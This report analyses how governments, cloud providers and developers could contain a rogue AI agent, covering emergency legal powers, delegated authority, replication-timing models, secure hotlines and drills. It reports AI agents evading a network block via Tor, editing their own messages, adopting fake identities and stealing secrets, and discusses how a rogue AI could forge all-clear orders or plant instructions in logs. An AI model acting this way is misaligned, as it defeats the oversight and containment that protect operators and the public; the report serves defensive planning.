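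**Trading halts.** American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when share prices fall far enough, so nobody has to decide whether investors are panicking. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020.

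China's regulator suspended its stock market circuit breaker after four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in a leading share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. The regulator said the rule had a "magnet effect", because investors rushed to sell before the next limit stopped them. A rogue AI that knew what would trigger an emergency response could likewise speed up just before reaching that point, or trigger the response deliberately.

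Exchanges own the markets they halt, and most investors can wait 15 minutes for trading to resume. Automatically disconnecting a hospital's servers for that long could kill someone. Trading halts also end on a schedule, but reconnecting servers on a schedule would be reckless if a rogue agent were still running on them.

**Nuclear weapons.** In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some military commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Under the instructions that followed in 1959, which the National Security Archive has published, commanders could act only after certain kinds of attack, and only if there was clearly no time to get the president's decision. Their authority lasted until they could reach him or his successor.

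Later presidents kept the arrangement, but parts of it were not properly reviewed. Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe a plan for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. The plan applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved changes that separated the responses to the two countries and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

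This history supports putting conditions in writing, but it also shows that an extreme instruction can stay in force for years if few people are allowed to read it. Reviewers should therefore check delegated powers before anyone uses them as well as after. The comparison is otherwise poor, because a nuclear strike is irreversible and one president could authorise it, whereas most containment measures are reversible and involve several principals. Secrecy is also a bad fit for containment, because a cloud provider can't follow instructions it has never seen, and a rival government may mistake an unexplained shutdown for an attack.

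### What governments can already order

| Place | What officials can order quickly | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An export licence requirement for access to a company's models; emergency measures on the power grid | The first concerns foreign access; the second needs a presidential finding and lasts up to 15 days at a time |
| European Union | Developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model; cloud providers and other essential companies to take measures against a cyber incident | The first is a regulatory procedure; the second depends on each country's law |
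| United Kingdom | Temporary emergency regulations, if an event threatens serious damage | They lapse within 30 days, and within 7 unless Parliament approves them |
| China | Limits on network traffic in a particular area; suspension of a generative AI service | The first needs the State Council's decision or approval; the second mainly serves rules on content and security |

The US emergency power over the electric grid covers a "malicious act using electronic communication", a definition that could hinder its use against a rogue AI. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent that breaks into a power company while trying to get a high score on a test is acting maliciously. The US cybersecurity agency can issue its own emergency directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

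European cyber law is better suited to urgent cases. The NIS2 directive on network security lets national authorities give essential companies binding instructions with a deadline. The authorities normally give the company a chance to respond first, but can skip this step if it would hinder an immediate response. The AI Act applies directly to developers, but its procedures for risky systems allow up to 15 working days for corrective action.

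China already has a list of many of the companies it might need to call. Zhang and colleagues describe rules from 2023 that require providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A developer testing an unreleased agent might not be on that list.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a system. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, and determine that an incident had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would carry out the order itself because the bill gives officials no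 access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. A court can review the order later. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. The emergency section sets no expiry date for orders, so a company might have to sue to end one that officials had forgotten to lift.

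The bill might also not cover the cases that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The agent in the running example also started on a practice network. The bill was still in committee in late November.

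The FRONTIER Act would use a different threshold. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could issue an order before any harm occurred, but officials might find "catastrophic" hard to apply to an agent that has so far only stolen passwords.

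The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* says that, under current law, ministers could not order companies to act if state hackers were found inside the country's water or energy networks. A cybersecurity bill would let a minister direct data centres, energy companies and other regulated businesses to act if the threat endangered national security and the order was necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally consult the company first and put a copy of the order before Parliament, with exceptions for national security. In the running example, this power could apply to the cloud provider or the electricity company, whereas the American bill is aimed at the developer.

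Some members of Parliament want to go further and create a "last-resort" power to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text. The government resisted a similar amendment in the House of Lords, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is true of a model running in Virginia, but it is a weaker objection to a power over machines in Britain, because that power could at least remove the copies there.

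None of these laws lets the people who understand the models best give the order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both the United States and China. The American centre that tests frontier models can't decide whether a company releases them, and China has no body with clear authority to evaluate such risks. An official with the power to order a shutdown should have a named technical adviser who is available at any hour.

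### The June 2026 order

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get an advanced model switched off within hours. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version without a licence.

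Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm, Washington time, without details of the security concern. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

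The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic was assessing an order against itself, and the government had not published its evidence. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

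The shutdown took hours to carry out and more than two weeks to correct. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the department previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that a bill in Congress would give it authority over such use. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that private letters of this kind are common for chip exports, but that none had been this broad.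 It adds that some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

The order has serious gaps as a model for containing a rogue AI. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them, so it might not have affected an escaped agent in a company's own test environment. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to investigate an escape. It also deprived cyber defenders of a tool they were using. An emergency order should therefore exempt named responders from the start, state its technical grounds at least to the company, and expire unless an official renews it.

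### The case for acting first

Delegating authority to act matters most when waiting for approval could lose the only chance to contain the AI. An agent confined to three rented machines is a small problem for their owner, but once it has copies in places nobody has identified, even unanimous approval may come too late.

The model gives rough estimates of how often approval would come in time. Suppose the agent can still be contained for four hours on average, and the chance of losing containment is the same in each minute until then. Ignoring refusals, five approvals sought one after another would all arrive in time in only 13% of cases. Asking all five people at once raises this to 37%, and waiting for only three of the five to reply raises it to 69%. A duty officer who acts after ten minutes without asking would be in time in 96% of cases.

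The advantage shrinks if the window is longer. If it averages four days, five approvals in turn would arrive in time in about 90% of cases, and the parties might prefer a careful discussion. But they can't know the window's length in advance, and they can reverse an unnecessary isolation more easily than they can recover a lost opportunity. Delegation also helps responders who would act anyway, because an engineer with a list of permitted measures is less likely to improvise a harmful one.

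### Five objections and their safeguards

Most alarms will probably be false, and a duty officer who can act alone will act on some of them. Strictly limiting what the officer can do works better than requiring near-certainty. Isolating one machine for an hour does so little harm that even a weak alarm can justify it. Cutting off a regional network requires much stronger evidence, and the officer should not have the power to order it at all. A compensation fund would make small mistakes easier to forgive.

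An official could abuse an emergency power to punish a company, help its competitor or search its systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) raises a similar worry about a clause tabled in October that would give the British government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere. Requiring evidence from two parties makes abuse harder, as does separating the power to isolate a machine from the power to read its contents. An order that expires after two hours is also less useful for extortion than one that lasts until a court overturns it.

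China could mistake a sudden American operation against a rogue AI for an attack, especially if it disabled Chinese machines. Limiting each officer's delegated authority to machines in their own country would reduce this risk. The American officer would isolate machines in the United States and send the addresses of those in China over the hotline, and a Chinese officer would decide what to do about them. This would slow the response, and the rogue AI could exploit the limit by moving to a country that doesn't answer the hotline. Governments will probably accept these drawbacks, because a military exchange between nuclear powers could be worse than the incident itself.

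Advance approval can weaken accountability. If five principals approve a measure in advance, each can later blame the others or the officer. The arrangement should name the person who decided, record their evidence at the time and send the record to an outside reviewer. It should protect an officer who followed the rules in good faith, as the 2003 task force recommended for grid operators, but not one who ignored them. The principals should remain responsible for the rules they wrote, so that the officer does not become a scapegoat.

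The hardest objection to answer is that a rogue AI could exploit responders' power to act without asking first. An AI that knew the triggers could plant false evidence to make responders disconnect a hospital, a rival or the systems that were tracking it. The parties could publish the powers but keep the exact thresholds and the location of decoys secret. They could also require evidence from a log that the agent can't write to, and cap the number of machines that automatic triggers may isolate before a person looks. They should exempt the monitors and the responders' own communications from automatic isolation. A sufficiently capable AI might still exploit the rules, but it could also exploit a slow committee by acting before the committee met.

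These safeguards work well for small, reversible measures but badly for large ones, which can do harm that remains after the authorisation expires, such as the death of a patient during a power cut. It therefore makes sense to delegate widely at the bottom of the containment ladder and require explicit human approval from the affected governments at the top.

### When the delegate is an AI

An AI system could carry out some of these measures faster than any duty officer. For example, a defending AI could compare two companies' logs, find the same stolen password in both and disable it within seconds.

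Letting an AI act without asking first is easiest to justify inside its principal's own systems. An electricity company, for example, can authorise its AI to lock accounts and isolate office computers while leaving the grid controls to engineers. The company would suffer most of the harm from a mistake, and it can withdraw the permission at any time.

An AI that works for an electricity company should follow the joint protocol only on the company's instructions. If a machine's owner orders an outside agent to stop working on it, that order should override the instructions of the agent's principal. Otherwise, an American agent with permission to delete one file in a Chinese data centre could carry on after the Chinese owner objected. But owners shouldn't be able to stop measures on other people's machines, because a government could then protect a rogue AI that was harming its rivals.

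If two valid instructions conflict and no rule covers the case, the responding AI should take no new action and call a person on each side. It should keep existing isolation in place, because stopping entirely could release the rogue AI. Both sides would need to verify the source of orders, because the rogue AI would gain most from forging an order to stop.

American and Chinese AI systems that obey their governments could exchange evidence in seconds. But they would still need approval before taking any joint action, and neither government would want the other's systems in its networks.

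The two governments can still gain much of the speed by giving each system limited authority in its own country. For example, they could agree that if their systems' logs show the same address and stolen password, each system will isolate the affected machines in its own country and send the other a signed record. Neither system would enter the other country's networks. China wouldn't have to trust the American AI's intentions, because Chinese engineers could check whether the malicious traffic had stopped. The systems would have to refer anything outside the agreed list to people, which would take longer.

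AI delegates bring their own risks. The rogue AI could plant text in a log that a defending AI mistakes for an instruction. If several principals use the same model, their delegates may make the same mistake, so five approvals from copies of one system are closer to one independent approval than to five. A limit on the number of actions per hour would help stop the two sides' systems from triggering each other's responses, but it would also slow a justified response.

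### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

The US and Chinese leaders may have already limited some of this. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", but then saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

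The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

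The 2026 understanding appears to cover much more than an earlier one, but the evidence for it is weaker. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it.

Under either of Bessent's wordings, the understanding would not affect most containment. A cloud provider that isolates a rented machine is not taking military action, even if an AI makes the decision. But if a military cyber unit sends an AI to delete copies in another country, that is a military decision, so the broad wording would require a human. The narrow wording would require one only if the operation is "major", a term neither government has defined. Deleting a few files probably isn't major, but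 disabling a foreign data centre might be.

It is also unclear whether approval in advance counts as involvement. The more natural reading is that a person must approve the particular action at the time. An official who writes the rules in January has some part in what an AI does under them in June, but if that were enough, almost any autonomous weapon would comply and the understanding would mean very little. A joint protocol could require approval at the time for every measure that crosses a border, military or not, and allow automatic action only within each country's own networks.

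## Testing the arrangement before it is needed

Requiring a person to approve every cross-border measure is reasonable only if the approval can arrive before the AI has spread too far. Officials can estimate beforehand whether it would arrive in time by working through the same hypothetical emergency under several arrangements and timing each step. They can then hold drills and replace the estimates with measurements.

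### One emergency, three arrangements

Suppose the agent in the running example copies its weights to a rented machine abroad and starts a copy there. Each copy then looks for another machine. Timing starts with the first copy, and the responders succeed if they isolate every machine that holds a copy before there are too many to find.

Five principals take part in the decision, as in the earlier sign-off model. In the first arrangement, ad hoc contact, they have prepared nothing and look up each other's phone numbers during the emergency. In the second, they have a hotline, named contacts and a response protocol that lets three of the five approve a measure. The third adds pre-delegated authority, so a duty officer in each country may isolate machines there without seeking approval first, because the owners can reconnect them later.

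| Step | Ad hoc contact | Hotline and protocol | The same with pre-delegated authority | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | The developer has the same monitors in each case |
| Confirm | 24 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Strangers need a day to match their logs; named contacts need 90 minutes |
| Declare | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Without a duty panel, somebody has to persuade each government separately |
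| Notify | 12 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | Hotline staff have to check and translate the warning, then find the right engineers |
| Decide | 10 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes | Five principals reply in turn; three of five agree; one officer acts alone |
| Contain | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | Staff have rehearsed the measures only in the second and third arrangements |
| **Time to containment** | **57 hours** | **8 hours** | **6 hours 10 minutes** | Each step starts when the one before it ends |
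| Stand down | 240 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without agreed conditions, the parties argue about when it is safe to reconnect |

Every figure is an assumption, including those for the decision, which come from the sign-off model's invented reply times. The one real case to compare them with is a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the institute contained it within roughly an hour of discovering it. An agent had set off the institute's alarm by using Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around a block. But the institute was dealing with its own research systems and needed nobody else's consent.

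### Ten doublings

Suppose the number of copies of the agent doubles with a fixed doubling time *d*, so that one copy becomes 2^(*t*/*d*) copies after time *t*. If containment fails once the agent has multiplied a thousandfold, it fails after about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time until containment fails | Ad hoc contact (57 hours) | Hotline and protocol (8 hours) | With pre-delegated authority (6 hours 10 minutes) |
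|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 60 hours | In time by 3 hours | In time by 52 hours | In time by nearly 54 hours |
| 1 hour | About 10 hours | Too late | In time by 2 hours | In time by nearly 4 hours |
| 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours | Too late | Too late | Too late |

These growth rates are not measurements, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't provide any. Growth might also be uneven. An agent could run out of suitable machines and slow down, or it could break into one large cloud account and pass the thousandfold limit in a single step.

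Ad hoc contact works only at the slowest rate, and only barely. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for about 36 hours. If the first warning went unread for that long instead of 12 hours, the total would rise to 81 hours and even the slowest agent would escape.

Most of the improvement comes from the hotline and the protocol, which save 49 hours. Pre-delegated authority saves less than two more hours and doesn't change the outcome at any of the three rates. On these figures, it would change the outcome only if the copies doubled every 37 to 48 minutes.

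The difference between the arrangements matters more if other assumptions change. If containment fails after a hundredfold increase, an agent that doubles every hour leaves responders about 6.6 hours, and only the third arrangement is fast enough. The same is true if the protocol requires all five principals to agree. Even if officials asked everyone at once, collecting all five replies would take 4.6 hours on average, so the second arrangement would need 10.6 hours in total. Acting sooner also leaves fewer copies to clean up. At one doubling an hour, there would be about 72 after 6 hours 10 minutes and 256 after 8 hours.

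None of the arrangements speeds up detection. If the developer took six hours to notice the agent instead of one, both prepared arrangements would miss the ten-hour limit. If it took eight days, as OpenAI did in July, all three would fail at every rate.

If the agent doubles every 15 minutes, it wins before the hotline message reaches the engineers, so faster approval makes no difference. Only automatic triggers could help, and each company can set them only on its own machines.

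Responders can set the agent back without finding every copy at once. Removing nine copies in ten sets it back by 3.3 doublings, which is 20 hours at the slowest rate (one doubling every six hours) and 50 minutes at the fastest (one every 15 minutes). To stop the number of copies from growing, responders have to remove half of them in every doubling period. A well-staffed team might manage that by hand at the slowest rate, but would need automation at the fastest.

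### When the message is late, false or unreadable

In the model, every message arrives, and the recipient understands and believes it. A rogue AI would have good reason to interfere with any of these steps, and the links can also fail on their own.

According to Shivam, when somebody publicly challenged the agent that had used fake identities in the British test, it edited its own earlier messages and considered taking on a new identity. An agent with these skills could pose as a duty officer, and the most useful message for it to forge would be an all-clear.

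Digital signatures make messages harder to forge. The sender's computer uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But the agents of 19 July stole hundreds of secrets from OpenAI, and an agent that stole the signing key could sign any message. Each duty officer should keep the key on a separate device that signs only when a person presses a button. Messages also need a number and a time, so that an agent can't pass off a genuine "all clear" from last month's drill as new. Recipients should save their own copies, which the sender can't edit later.

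The checks on a message should depend on what the message asks for. A signature could be enough for a request to isolate one machine, because a mistake is easy to reverse. Before lifting containment, the recipient should call back on a number it already has and confirm the request with a second person.

If the duty officers coordinate by company email, a rogue AI agent on the company's network can read their plans, delete their messages or lock them out. They need a printed contact list, a separate link with its own accounts and devices, and a backup that works differently from that link. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963, for example, had a telegraph cable through northern Europe and a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

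Two links are much better than one only if they don't fail together. If each is down 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both are down 0.25% of the time. If both depend on a network that is down 2% of the time, both are down at least eight times as often. In the running example, the shared weakness could easily be electricity, because the agent is attacking the company that supplies it, so the backup link needs batteries or a generator.

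**Missing interpreters.** Much of an urgent warning is predictable, so the parties can translate that part in advance. A form with numbered fields for the addresses, times and requested measures means the same in English and Chinese. The parties then need interpreters mainly for free text and phone calls, and should have a second one on call. Machine translation can serve as a stopgap on a computer that isn't connected to the affected networks, but a person should check the translation of any request to shut something down.

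If the duty officer doesn't acknowledge a call within, say, five minutes, the system should ring a deputy, and then the deputy's manager. The deputy must have the same powers as the duty officer, or the call will reach someone who can only pass it on.

The parties can find many of these faults with regular test calls, including some at night and on public holidays. They should make some of the calls on the backup link, since a fault in a link that nobody uses can go unnoticed for years. Even if 20 test calls in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at that rate, 20 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20). After 52 successful weekly calls, that upper limit falls below 6%.

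Test calls would give some warning if a government stopped answering them during a dispute, though they can't show whether it would answer a real call while it was angry. Washington and Beijing could start making test calls before they agree on which incidents their planned channel should cover.

### What to measure in a drill

A useful drill gives the parties measured times to replace the guesses in the table above. It should produce at least three.

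The first is the time it takes to reach someone authorized to order the measure. The clock starts when the caller first tries to get through and stops when that person answers. Reaching a switchboard operator, an automatic reply or an engineer who has to ask a manager doesn't count.

The next measure is how long the parties take to agree on a correct description of the incident. The organisers give each party different logs, as would happen in a real attack. Every half hour, each party separately writes down which agent is involved, where it is running, what it has reached and how sure they are. The clock stops only when the answers agree and are correct, since all five parties could agree on the wrong machine.

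The last is the time to a confirmed shutdown. The organisers can plant a harmless program on machines whose owners have agreed to take part, and hide a few copies from the responders. The clock stops when an observer has checked that no copy is still running. The person who gave the shutdown order shouldn't confirm the result, because it is easy to overlook a copy, as OpenAI did in July.

The organisers should publish the slowest result as well as the average. If nine drills take one hour each and a tenth takes 12, the average is 2.1 hours, but an agent that doubles every hour would have escaped during the tenth. Some drills should be false alarms, to test whether responders can decide to do nothing. Others should continue until the owners have restored their services.

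Drills can themselves cause harm, so nobody should rehearse a shutdown on a hospital's live servers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but to use AI attackers only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. It recommends drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting. However, the guidance is written for a single organisation, so a developer could follow it fully without ever contacting a cloud provider abroad.

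### What official exercises have tested

In June 2024 CISA held what it called the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario without touching real systems. At a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

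Participants in the CISA exercise looked at what information they could share, how companies would respond and where government and industry could work together. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the definition of an incident they used. It covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that the AI enables or creates, and to the information on them, if the incident disrupts the system's behaviour and requires intervention. This definition fits a rogue AI badly, because the agent in the running example may be working perfectly, and the electricity company's control systems have no connection to it until it breaks in.

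A second exercise tested a draft playbook for collaborating on AI incidents, this time with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. The page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives for both exercises but no response times. Participants probably learned whom to call, which is valuable, but outsiders can't tell how long the calls would take.

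Official exercises since then have mostly dealt with related problems. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for its second AI tabletop exercise. The exercise was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

In October, CISA was preparing another series of exercises, for infrastructure operators who need to isolate compromised systems and restore essential services. The acting director gave no start date, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. The series isn't specific to AI, but it would suit the electricity company, which has to be able to run the grid while its control systems are cut off. CISA started the wider programme in discussion with the other members of the Five Eyes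 intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), which could make joint exercises easier.

On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and infrastructure. It urged organisations to exercise their response plans regularly and to name staff authorised to contain an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* also cites a finding by the security company Elastic that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A duty officer facing a rogue AI may have just as little time, although those attackers are people with AI tools.

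CISA has run the most relevant exercises, but it may have less influence over what comes next because it is not on the White House's AI task force, which is designing the national reporting process. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Private exercises address rogue AI more directly. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have been working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to an Axios report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises. Some of the planning reportedly covers how to educate Congress after a major incident, which won't help an electricity company respond during one.

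The research institute RAND ran 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. It also ran a separate series of seven two-hour games about a foreign influence campaign. Although these games did not involve a rogue AI, RAND found that players in them also struggled to identify the source and choose a response within a useful time. The players lacked ways to coordinate with allies.

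### How the 2026 country study rates preparation

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Chinese institutions wrote most of the study, and a co-lead was from the University of Cambridge. The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 and counted exercises and incident responses since January 2024.

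One of the study's 22 indicators covers emergency response. For each country, the researchers answered yes or no to six questions: whether it has an emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements for agencies to coordinate, exercises with AI scenarios, experience of handling a real AI incident, reviews afterwards, and records of recovery. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers.

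| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A plan and a review, plus either coordination or recovery, plus either an exercise or a real response |
| A | A plan, plus coordination, review or recovery, plus either an exercise or a real response |
| B | A plan, plus coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response |
| D | None of those three |

About 40% of the countries reached tier S or A, which the researchers describe as having "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds reached those tiers for monitoring risks, but only 6 of the 24 did so for reporting incidents and near-misses, and 7 for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. Tier A on the cross-border indicator requires a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, so at least seven have done that. The researchers give no overall scores and say that readers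 shouldn't treat the study as a ranking.

The ratings reflect fairly well what governments have published, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a government could stop a rogue AI. A country can reach tier S without holding any exercise if it has handled a real AI incident, which could have been a wave of deepfake fraud. It can reach tier B with two documents, a plan and a list of who is responsible for what. None of the six questions is about how long anything took. The ratings could also be too low, since a government may keep its plans and exercises secret. The World Internet Conference researchers acknowledge that they may have missed arrangements for which they found no public evidence.

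A documented plan shows that somebody has thought about the problem and gives officials something to follow. To show that they can carry it out, responders have to do so under realistic conditions while somebody else checks the result. OpenAI's automatic stop, for example, failed in September. The UK AI Security Institute contained its July incident quickly, but we can't infer from that how long it would need if two companies and a foreign government were involved.

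Other fields already rehearse emergencies across borders. The study cites Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff for a disease outbreak. A first exercise for AI could be much smaller, with one developer, one cloud provider and two governments trying to find and stop a harmless program in both countries. They would have to repeat it regularly, because people change jobs, companies replace their systems, and newer models may spread faster than the one they planned for.
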